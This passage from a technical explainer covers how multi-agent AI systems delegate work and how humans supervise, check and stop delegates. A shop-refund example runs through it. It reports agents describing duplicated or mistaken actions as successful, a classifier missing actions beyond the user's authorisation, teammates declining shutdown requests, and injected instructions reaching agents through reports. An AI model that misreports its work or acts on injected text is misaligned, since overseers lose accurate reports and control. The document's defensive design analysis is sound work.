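Delegation makes the second mistake easier to make. If the first billing agent fails and the support agent starts another, the new one does not have the first one's key. The key should come from the task, for example "duplicate-refund-4417", so that both agents send the same one. Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action. If the first billing agent had asked to refund charge B and the second used the same key to refund charge A, a service that follows Li's billing rules would reject the second request because its details differ.

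A key would not have prevented the original double repayment. The bank's reversal and the shop's refund are separate operations in separate systems, so the shop has to know about the reversal before it decides whether to issue a refund.

Some software retries failed requests without the model's involvement. In Li's tests, this reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents rarely noticed when they had done something twice, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where this happened.

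These results partly support a claim from MAST, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to fix multi-agent failures. Better models nearly eliminated duplicates when a check could show what had happened. Otherwise, even strong models often failed, and the remedy was to change the service.

### Agents that wait for each other

Some failures produce neither an error nor a report. Suppose the billing agent needs the support agent's approval to refund more than $50. It sends a message and waits for a reply, but the support agent is waiting for the billing agent's report. Neither can continue, a situation programmers call a deadlock.

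*When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that multi-agent systems were significantly more likely than single agents to get stuck in cycles on two benchmarks with many sequential steps, one for command-line work and one for building software. It attributed many of these cycles to communication between agents and conflicts over shared resources.

In plain call-and-return, an invoker waits for its delegates but they do not wait for it, so a deadlock can occur only if something else makes them wait, such as a message that requires a reply or a file that both agents need. Handoffs avoid deadlock because only one agent is active at a time, although two agents can still pass a customer back and forth. Teams of persistent agents are the most prone to deadlock because any member may wait for any other.

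A turn limit may not end a deadlock, because a waiting agent takes no turns. A time limit ends it with a visible failure. The harness could also record which agent is waiting for which, and refuse any wait that would complete a cycle. In the shop, the support agent could avoid the deadlock by stating in the task message how much the billing agent may refund.

### Structured concurrency

Programmers dealt with lost errors and forgotten tasks long before language models. In *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018), Nathaniel J. Smith, who created the Python library Trio, argues that a program should not start a background task and move on. In Trio, a program starts tasks inside a block called a nursery and cannot leave the block until every task has finished. If one task fails, the nursery cancels the others and passes the error to the surrounding code, so errors do not disappear unless the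 program deliberately discards them.

Foreground call-and-return satisfies this rule because the invoker cannot continue until its delegates have finished. Background delegates and forks satisfy it only if the harness keeps the invoker from finishing before they do. Claude Code does this for nested subagents in interactive terminal sessions but not for background ones in scripted runs.

The rule would have kept the Async-RBench run from ending while a required subagent was still working. Samway and colleagues got a similar effect by instructing the lead agent to collect every report before finishing. A harness that enforced the rule would not depend on the model following an instruction, but it would need a time limit for stuck delegates.

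Cancelling every other task after one failure suits agents less well. If one of ten delegates fails, the work of the other nine may still be valid and has already cost money. *Dittany* notes that failed runs can contain useful work from agents that the failure did not affect. Codex's batch tool keeps the other rows when one fails, which seems the better default for independent tasks.

In a handoff, the agent that passes on the customer finishes before the agent that receives her. If the application's run counts as the block, a handoff still follows the rule, because only one agent is active at a time and any error reaches the application. A persistent subagent that outlives its invoker breaks the rule by design, so something else has to monitor it.

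### Supervision trees

In Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, some processes, called supervisors, only start, watch and restart others. When a process fails, its supervisor follows a rule that the programmer chose in advance. It may restart only that process, all the processes in its group, or the failed process and those that started after it. If there are more than a set number of failures within a set time, the supervisor stops its processes and then itself, and the supervisor above it in the tree deals with the problem.

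Delegation also produces a tree, but the invoker is a language model that decides case by case what to do about a failure. Fixed rules have to come from the harness or other software.

| Model | Does the delegate end before its invoker? | What can restart it after a visible failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return, foreground | Yes | The invoker, or the harness by fixed rules |
| Call-and-return, background | Only if the harness makes the invoker wait | The invoker, or the harness by fixed rules |
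| Fork | Only if the harness makes the invoker wait | The invoker, or the harness by fixed rules |
| Handoff | No, because the first agent has already finished | The application |
| Persistent subagent | Not necessarily | The invoker while it is available, otherwise separate software or a person |

Any of the models could therefore run under a supervisor, but few of the systems described here have a complete one. Farrelly's system comes close, since the platform retries a failed delegate once and then passes the error upwards. Volt similarly retries malformed answers a limited number of times. Claude Code's supervisor process for background sessions does less, because it does not restart them after the computer shuts down.

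Restarting a language model also differs from restarting a process. An Erlang process restarts from a known starting state, which helps when the fault came from damaged memory or unlucky timing. A delegate's starting state includes its task message. If that message leaves out the bank's reversal, a new billing agent won't know about it either and will probably make the same mistake.

A restarted delegate may also take different steps, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. It could refund the other charge, or send the customer a second email with different wording. Restarting does not undo the first delegate's actions outside its own context, so the new one needs to check the records before it acts.

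Resuming a failed delegate keeps what it learned, along with any wrong conclusions in its history. Ke argues that agents need a way to undo their actions while remembering why those actions failed, and that ordinary operating-system processes do not provide this. A payment can only be reversed by another payment, so even a better harness could not undo every action.

Finally, a supervisor restarts a process because it has failed visibly. If a billing agent wrongly refunded $60 and reported success, the supervisor would treat it as having finished normally. If the support agent discovers the mistake, rerunning the same task could make it worse. The support agent first has to find out what the billing agent did, then write a new task message that includes the bank's reversal and asks for the $60 back.

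## How do people supervise and stop delegates?

The billing agent reported its mistaken refund as a success, so no restart rule would have caught it. A person could have refused the refund before it went out, or stopped the agent while it was looking up the charges. Either chance depends on the delegate's permissions, who receives its requests for approval, where the automatic checks run, and who can watch and stop the work.

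### Whose permissions apply?

In Claude Code, a permission mode sets which actions Claude can take without asking the user. A developer can give a subagent its own mode, but the main conversation's mode determines whether it takes effect. The table gives Anthropic's rules for ordinary subagents.

| Main conversation's mode | What the mode does | Does the subagent's own mode apply? |
|---|---|---|
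| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network | Usually, but never if it is bypassPermissions |
| dontAsk | Denies any action that would need a prompt | Usually, but never if it is bypassPermissions |
| Plan | Lets Claude research and propose changes but not make them | No |
| acceptEdits | Lets Claude edit files in the working directory without asking | No |
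| Auto | Has a second model, the classifier, review actions instead of the user | No |
| bypassPermissions | Lets almost everything run without asking | No |

A permissive mode in the main conversation therefore replaces the subagent's stricter one. Suppose the shop's developer sets the billing agent to Manual mode so that a staff member sees every refund. If the staff member's session is in auto mode, the billing agent also runs in auto mode, and the classifier decides on the refund.

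A subagent's stricter permission setting has no effect when the session is in auto mode. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode by default since Claude Code version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, where the stricter setting has no effect either.

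A permission rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, and one that requires a prompt still produces it in auto mode. These rules cover the whole session, so the shop could use one to send every refund to a staff member for approval. To restrict a single subagent, the developer can leave a tool off its list, but a code reviewer without editing tools can still change files if it can run shell commands.

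According to OpenAI's June guide, Codex applies the user's current choices to each new child agent, including any sandbox and approval settings changed during the session, even if the custom agent's file sets different defaults. So if a developer marks an agent as read-only in its file but the user has widened access for the session, that agent probably gets the wider access too.

Hermes gives a child all but a few of its parent's tools, and the model cannot choose others. Nous Research explains that this prevents a model from granting a child capabilities the parent lacks. The restriction also rules out the shop's design, in which a support agent without payment tools calls a billing agent that has them. An optional plugin allows such designs by running a child under another profile, with that profile's credentials. Nous Research advises listing only profiles whose keys and terminal access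 the user is willing to let the agent use.

A fork in Claude Code has the same tools as its parent. It has no definition of its own where a developer could set a stricter permission mode, so it presumably runs with its parent's permissions.

In a handoff, the receiving agent brings its own tools. When a support agent hands off to a billing agent, for example, the limits on the support agent no longer apply. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes attaching the permission to the tool instead. If the developer marks a refund tool as needing approval, every call to it needs approval, even after a handoff.

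Permissions matter most for long-lived delegates. A teammate in a Claude Code agent team starts in the lead's permission mode, unless that mode is dontAsk, and Anthropic says the user can change the teammate's mode only after it has started. Suppose a staff member switches the lead to bypassPermissions on Monday to clear out old test data, the lead then starts a billing teammate, and the staff member switches the lead back to Manual on Tuesday. Because the teammate's mode was set when it started, it would apparently keep working without prompts until the staff member changed its mode too.

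The same mode does less harm with a delegate that runs for two minutes, because it covers only the task the user had in mind. A delegate that runs for a week will receive tasks the user had not thought of when choosing the mode.

### Who receives requests for approval?

When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The user can approve it, or press Esc to refuse that one action while the subagent carries on. If the user's answer covers more than one action, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation.

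Suppose a subagent writing tests asks to run a script that resets the test database, and the programmer allows the script for the rest of the session. Claude and every later subagent can then run it without asking. This is convenient for further testing, but the script might reset the database while another subagent is still using the data.

Systems differ in what happens when no one is there to answer.

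| Situation | What happens to an action that needs approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, background subagent in an interactive session | The request appears in the main session |
| Claude Code, teammate | The request appears in the lead's session |
| Claude Code, scripted run with no mode set | The harness denies it, unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own code approves it |
| Claude Code, dontAsk mode | The harness denies it |
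| Claude Code, independent background session | The session waits, and agent view lists it under "Needs input" |
| Codex, interactive session | The request appears over the main thread, labelled with the thread it came from |
| Codex, no one available | The action fails, and the error goes to the parent |
| OpenAI's SDK | The run pauses until the application approves or rejects the action |

An automatic denial lets an unattended run continue, but the delegate may look for another way to do the task or leave part of it undone. If the shop checks complaints overnight in a scripted run, each delegate's task message should include an instruction to list any actions the harness refused. Otherwise a delegate might report that it handled every complaint when it issued none of the refunds. In Codex, the parent receives the error, so it doesn't depend on the delegate to mention it.

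A background session loses no work while it waits for an answer, but a question it asks on Friday evening may go unanswered until Monday. Agent view can send a notification when a session needs input, but only while the user has agent view open, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*.

In a handoff, the person in the conversation is often the wrong one to ask for approval. The billing agent is talking to the customer, who should not approve her own refund. With OpenAI's SDK, the application controls who gets the request. When the billing agent calls the refund tool, the SDK records a pending approval instead of running the tool, and returns it to the application with the saved state of the run. The application can send the request to a staff member, store the state, and resume the run when the answer arrives.

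The account may change while the billing agent waits for approval. For example, the bank might reverse the charge overnight, before the staff member approves the refund the next morning. The agent's context would still contain yesterday's records, so the refund tool should check the account again before it pays.

### How carefully people review requests

Delegation also increases the number of requests one person receives. If ten delegates each ask for five approvals, the user has to make 50 decisions about work they have not been following.

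Anthropic tested how well people make such decisions in a study of 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the testers saw one permission prompt that contained a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

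These figures probably understate how careful people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier works. But in ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and many probably approve them without reading.

The classifier also misses dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test, an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes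 to live systems themselves.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a scripted run, where there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The shop could therefore combine its delegates' proposed refunds into one list, with the evidence for each, for a staff member to approve.

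In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate that starts while the lead is in plan mode writes a plan and sends the lead an approval request. Anthropic says that Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, so the user can decide on individual actions but not on the plan.

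### Where do checks run?

A guardrail is an automatic check on an agent's input, its output, or a pending tool call. In OpenAI's SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails run whenever an agent calls a tool that has one.

Suppose a customer writes to the support agent, which hands her to the billing agent. The billing agent issues a refund and hands her to the delivery agent, which changes her address and writes the reply. The shop's developer has written five checks.

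| Check | Where the developer attached it | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|
| Block abusive messages | Support agent's input | Yes |
| Stop unless the customer has proved who she is | Billing agent's input | No, because the support agent was first |
| Promise at most $60 | Billing agent's output | No, because the delivery agent wrote the reply |
| Remove card numbers from the reply | Delivery agent's output | Yes |
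| Refund at most $60, once per order | Refund tool | Yes, when the billing agent calls it |

Neither of the billing agent's two checks runs after the handoff, so the refund goes ahead without them. Both would work if a customer wrote to that agent directly.

If the billing agent was the last one active when the customer writes again, the application starts the next run with that agent. The billing agent's input check should now run, but the shop may already have paid the refund. The support agent's check for abusive messages no longer runs, because the support agent isn't part of the new run.

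If the billing agent works as a tool instead, the support agent both receives the customer's message and writes the reply. Its guardrails then cover everything the customer writes and reads, but not what the billing agent does in between. An output guardrail on the support agent could block a message about a refund, but only after the refund had been issued. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need to check every tool call to put the check next to the tool that has the effect.

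In some designs, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already be working when a check fails. OpenAI recommends a blocking guardrail, which finishes before the agent starts, when starting the agent is costly or risky.

A check on one tool does not cover other routes to the same result. If the billing agent can also run shell commands that reach the payment system, a limit on the refund tool won't stop those commands. The check can also use only the information the developer passes to it. A $60 limit would have allowed the double repayment, because the tool's input included the order and the amount but not the bank's reversal.

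Claude Code lets developers run a script, called a hook, before each tool call. In Anthropic's example, a subagent may only read a database, so the hook inspects every shell command and blocks any that would change data. A hook in a subagent's definition runs only for that subagent, while one in the session's settings also covers other subagents and the main conversation.

Hooks can fail without blocking anything. On macOS and Linux, this happens if the developer forgets to make the script executable. If the user has not marked the project's folder as trusted, Claude Code runs the subagent but skips the hooks in its definition, and records this only in a debug log. Anthropic recommends testing the database hook by asking the subagent to change some data. For security work, OpenAI recommends instead refusing the action by default if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable. Claude Code's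 auto mode also refuses an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict.

### Checks when work leaves and returns

Auto mode also runs the classifier at the start and end of a delegation. Anthropic says the classifier judges whether an action fits what the user asked for, and reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Inside a subagent, the invoker's task message replaces the user's message. If the customer asked only for an explanation of two charges and Claude told a subagent to refund both, the refunds would then look to the classifier like the customer's own request. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's messages.

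When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because the subagent may have read something harmful. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the report instead of discarding the report. The warning can stop the invoker from building on bad work, but it cannot undo actions the subagent has already taken.

The final review does not apply to teammates. Instead, auto mode's classifier checks each message Claude sends to another agent before delivery, and the recipient never receives a blocked message.

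### What authority a report has

A delegate's report may repeat text from a web page or file that the user has never seen. If the invoker treated the report as the user's own words, whoever wrote that text could give the invoker instructions. A delegate can also make an honest mistake, as when the billing agent finds an old note and reports, "The manager has approved this refund." The note may have been about a different payment, and the billing agent has no power to approve refunds for the manager.

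Claude Code puts a header on each report stating that the report carries no authority from the user, and this header covers both cases. According to Anthropic, the scan inserts a backslash into text that imitates the harness's messages or the labels that mark a speaker's turn, so that the model reads it as ordinary text. It also adds a warning line at the top if the report imitates a system message or mentions settings that switch off permission prompts. It never removes or rewords anything.

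The header and the scan do not control what Claude does after reading the report. Any tool call the report leads to must still pass the session's permission checks and sandbox. In bypassPermissions mode, most actions run without a check, so the user depends much more on the model to ignore a bad instruction.

The harness marks each message between agents as coming from another Claude session, and no agent can approve a permission request on the user's behalf. If the harness denies an action to one teammate, that teammate can't get around the denial by asking another to do it.

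An invoker can still send instructions and corrections to its delegate, but these messages do not count as the user's answer to a pending permission request.

What a new agent inherits through a fork or handoff carries no such label. If the support agent told the customer that a manager had approved her refund, a billing agent that takes over the conversation should check the shop's records for the approval. Cai and colleagues warn more generally that inherited memory can spread harmful instructions from one agent to the next.

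### Who can see the work?

The invoker usually sees only the report, while the user can often see much more. In Claude Code, a panel below the prompt shows nested subagents as a tree, and the user can open a running subagent's transcript from it. The /tasks command lists everything running in a session's background, and Anthropic says the user can check on or stop each item there. In Codex, the /agent command switches between threads.

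Hermes logs each child's text, tool calls and results as the child works. It returns the log's location as soon as the child starts, so both the user and the parent agent can read the log. But Nous Research tells the parent not to keep checking transcripts while it waits, and reading them would put the child's bulky work back into the parent's context.

Agent view lists all of a user's background sessions, but not the subagents and teammates inside them. If ten sessions each run four subagents, the screen has ten rows for 50 agents. A small model writes much of the one-line summary in each row, so the user is reading one model's account of another's work. To check a particular subagent, the user has to open its session.

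In a handoff, the customer sees the replies but not the tool calls behind them. No invoker is watching either, so the shop needs logs that record which agent was active, what it received and which tools it called.

### Messages the invoker never reads

Teammates in Claude Code can message each other directly. Suppose the lead tells the billing teammate to hold all refunds until a staff member has checked them, and a support teammate then tells the billing teammate that one refund is urgent. The lead won't see that message or the reply unless either teammate reports it. The user can open both transcripts, but probably won't know to check them without already suspecting a problem.

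The shop could require its agents to record any agreement that affects money in the order's notes, where the lead and the staff can read it. Because an agent may fail to write the note, a check on the refund tool should enforce the hold even if teammates agree to something else.

### Steering a delegate before it acts

A user who spots a mistake can often correct the delegate without stopping it. In Claude Code, the user opens the subagent's transcript and types a message. If the subagent is waiting for a long command, pressing Ctrl+Enter sends the message and moves the command to the background, so the subagent can read the message sooner. The user can also message teammates directly, but the lead may then be working from outdated information about their tasks.

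In Hermes, a correction waits in a queue until the child reads it at its next step, so it doesn't interrupt a tool call already under way. If a staff member tells the billing agent "do not refund this order" while the refund request is running, the refund will go ahead.

If the child finishes before reading the correction, Hermes at least includes the correction's exact text in the result, with a note that it arrived too late. The support agent can then see that the report follows the old instructions.

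### Who can stop the work?

The table shows who can usually see and stop a delegate under each model.

| Model | Who can see the work in progress | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return, foreground | The user | The user, because the invoker is waiting |
| Call-and-return, background | The user, and in some systems the invoker | The user or the invoker |
| Fork | The user | The user or the invoker |
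| Handoff | Staff, through the application's logs | The application |
| Persistent subagent | The user, or staff who know where it runs | The user, or the invoker while it is available |

A handoff is the simplest to stop because only one agent is active. The application can end the run. If the run is waiting for approval, it can also reject the refund and let the billing agent explain the rejection to the customer.

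In Claude Code, whether Claude can restart a stopped subagent depends on who stopped it. If Claude did, it can restart the subagent by sending it a message. If the user did, the harness blocks Claude's message and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled. The user can resume the subagent by typing into its transcript while its row is still in the panel, which is 30 seconds after the stop. Once the user has resumed it, Claude's messages can restart it again too.

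Without this distinction, a staff member could stop a billing agent that was about to make a mistaken refund, and the support agent could then restart it to issue the refund anyway. The protection covers only the stopped subagent, so Claude could still start a new one with the same task. The staff member should therefore also tell Claude to drop the refund.

Teammates are harder for the lead to stop. The lead sends a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept or reject with an explanation. Even if it accepts, it first finishes its current request or tool call. This process protects work that the lead may wrongly think is complete, but it is a poor way to stop a teammate that is doing harm. The user can instead select the teammate and press x to stop it.

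Stopping a delegate should also deal with any agents it has started. In Hermes, stopping the whole session ends its background children and any descendants they are waiting for. The harness interrupts the lowest workers first and adds their partial results to their parent's. One of Hermes's interfaces also lets the user stop either a single worker or that worker and everything below it.

Cai and colleagues propose that an agent should need explicit permission to end others and, by default, should be able to end only its own direct children. The main agent may end any agent. The researchers found a system in which a subagent could end a sibling. At the shop, such a fault could let the delivery agent end the billing agent after the billing agent had issued a refund but before it had reported back, leaving the support agent without confirmation that the money had gone out.

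Closing the window may not stop a delegate. Typing /exit or pressing Ctrl+C twice while viewing a Claude Code background session closes the view but leaves the session running. To stop it, the user has to press Ctrl+X in agent view or use the stop command. In Hermes, deliberately closing a session ends its background children, but losing the connection leaves them running.

### Commands left running

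Programs that an agent starts can keep running after its turn ends. In Claude Code, a background subagent can finish its turn while a shell command is still running, and the harness notifies the subagent when the command ends. Suppose the billing agent starts a script that sends refund emails to 200 customers and reports that the emails are on their way. If the support agent then finds a mistake in the emails, the billing agent may no longer be active, but the script is still sending them. A staff member would have to find the script and stop it.

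Hermes prevents this by ending a child's remaining programs when the child finishes. However, a child could then report that a program is monitoring for the bank's notice when the harness is about to end that program. The result therefore lists the programs Hermes ended, so that the parent does not depend on the child's account. A child can also transfer up to three running programs to its parent, with a sentence explaining what each is for. The parent can then check on them and stop them.

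Stopping an agent or a program does not reverse what it has done. A stopped Hermes child returns the last text it wrote, which may not mention a refund it requested just before the stop. If Hermes restarts while a child is running, it records the outcome as unknown because it cannot determine which of the child's actions took effect. A staff member who stops a billing agent should therefore check the payment records before telling the customer that no refund has gone out.
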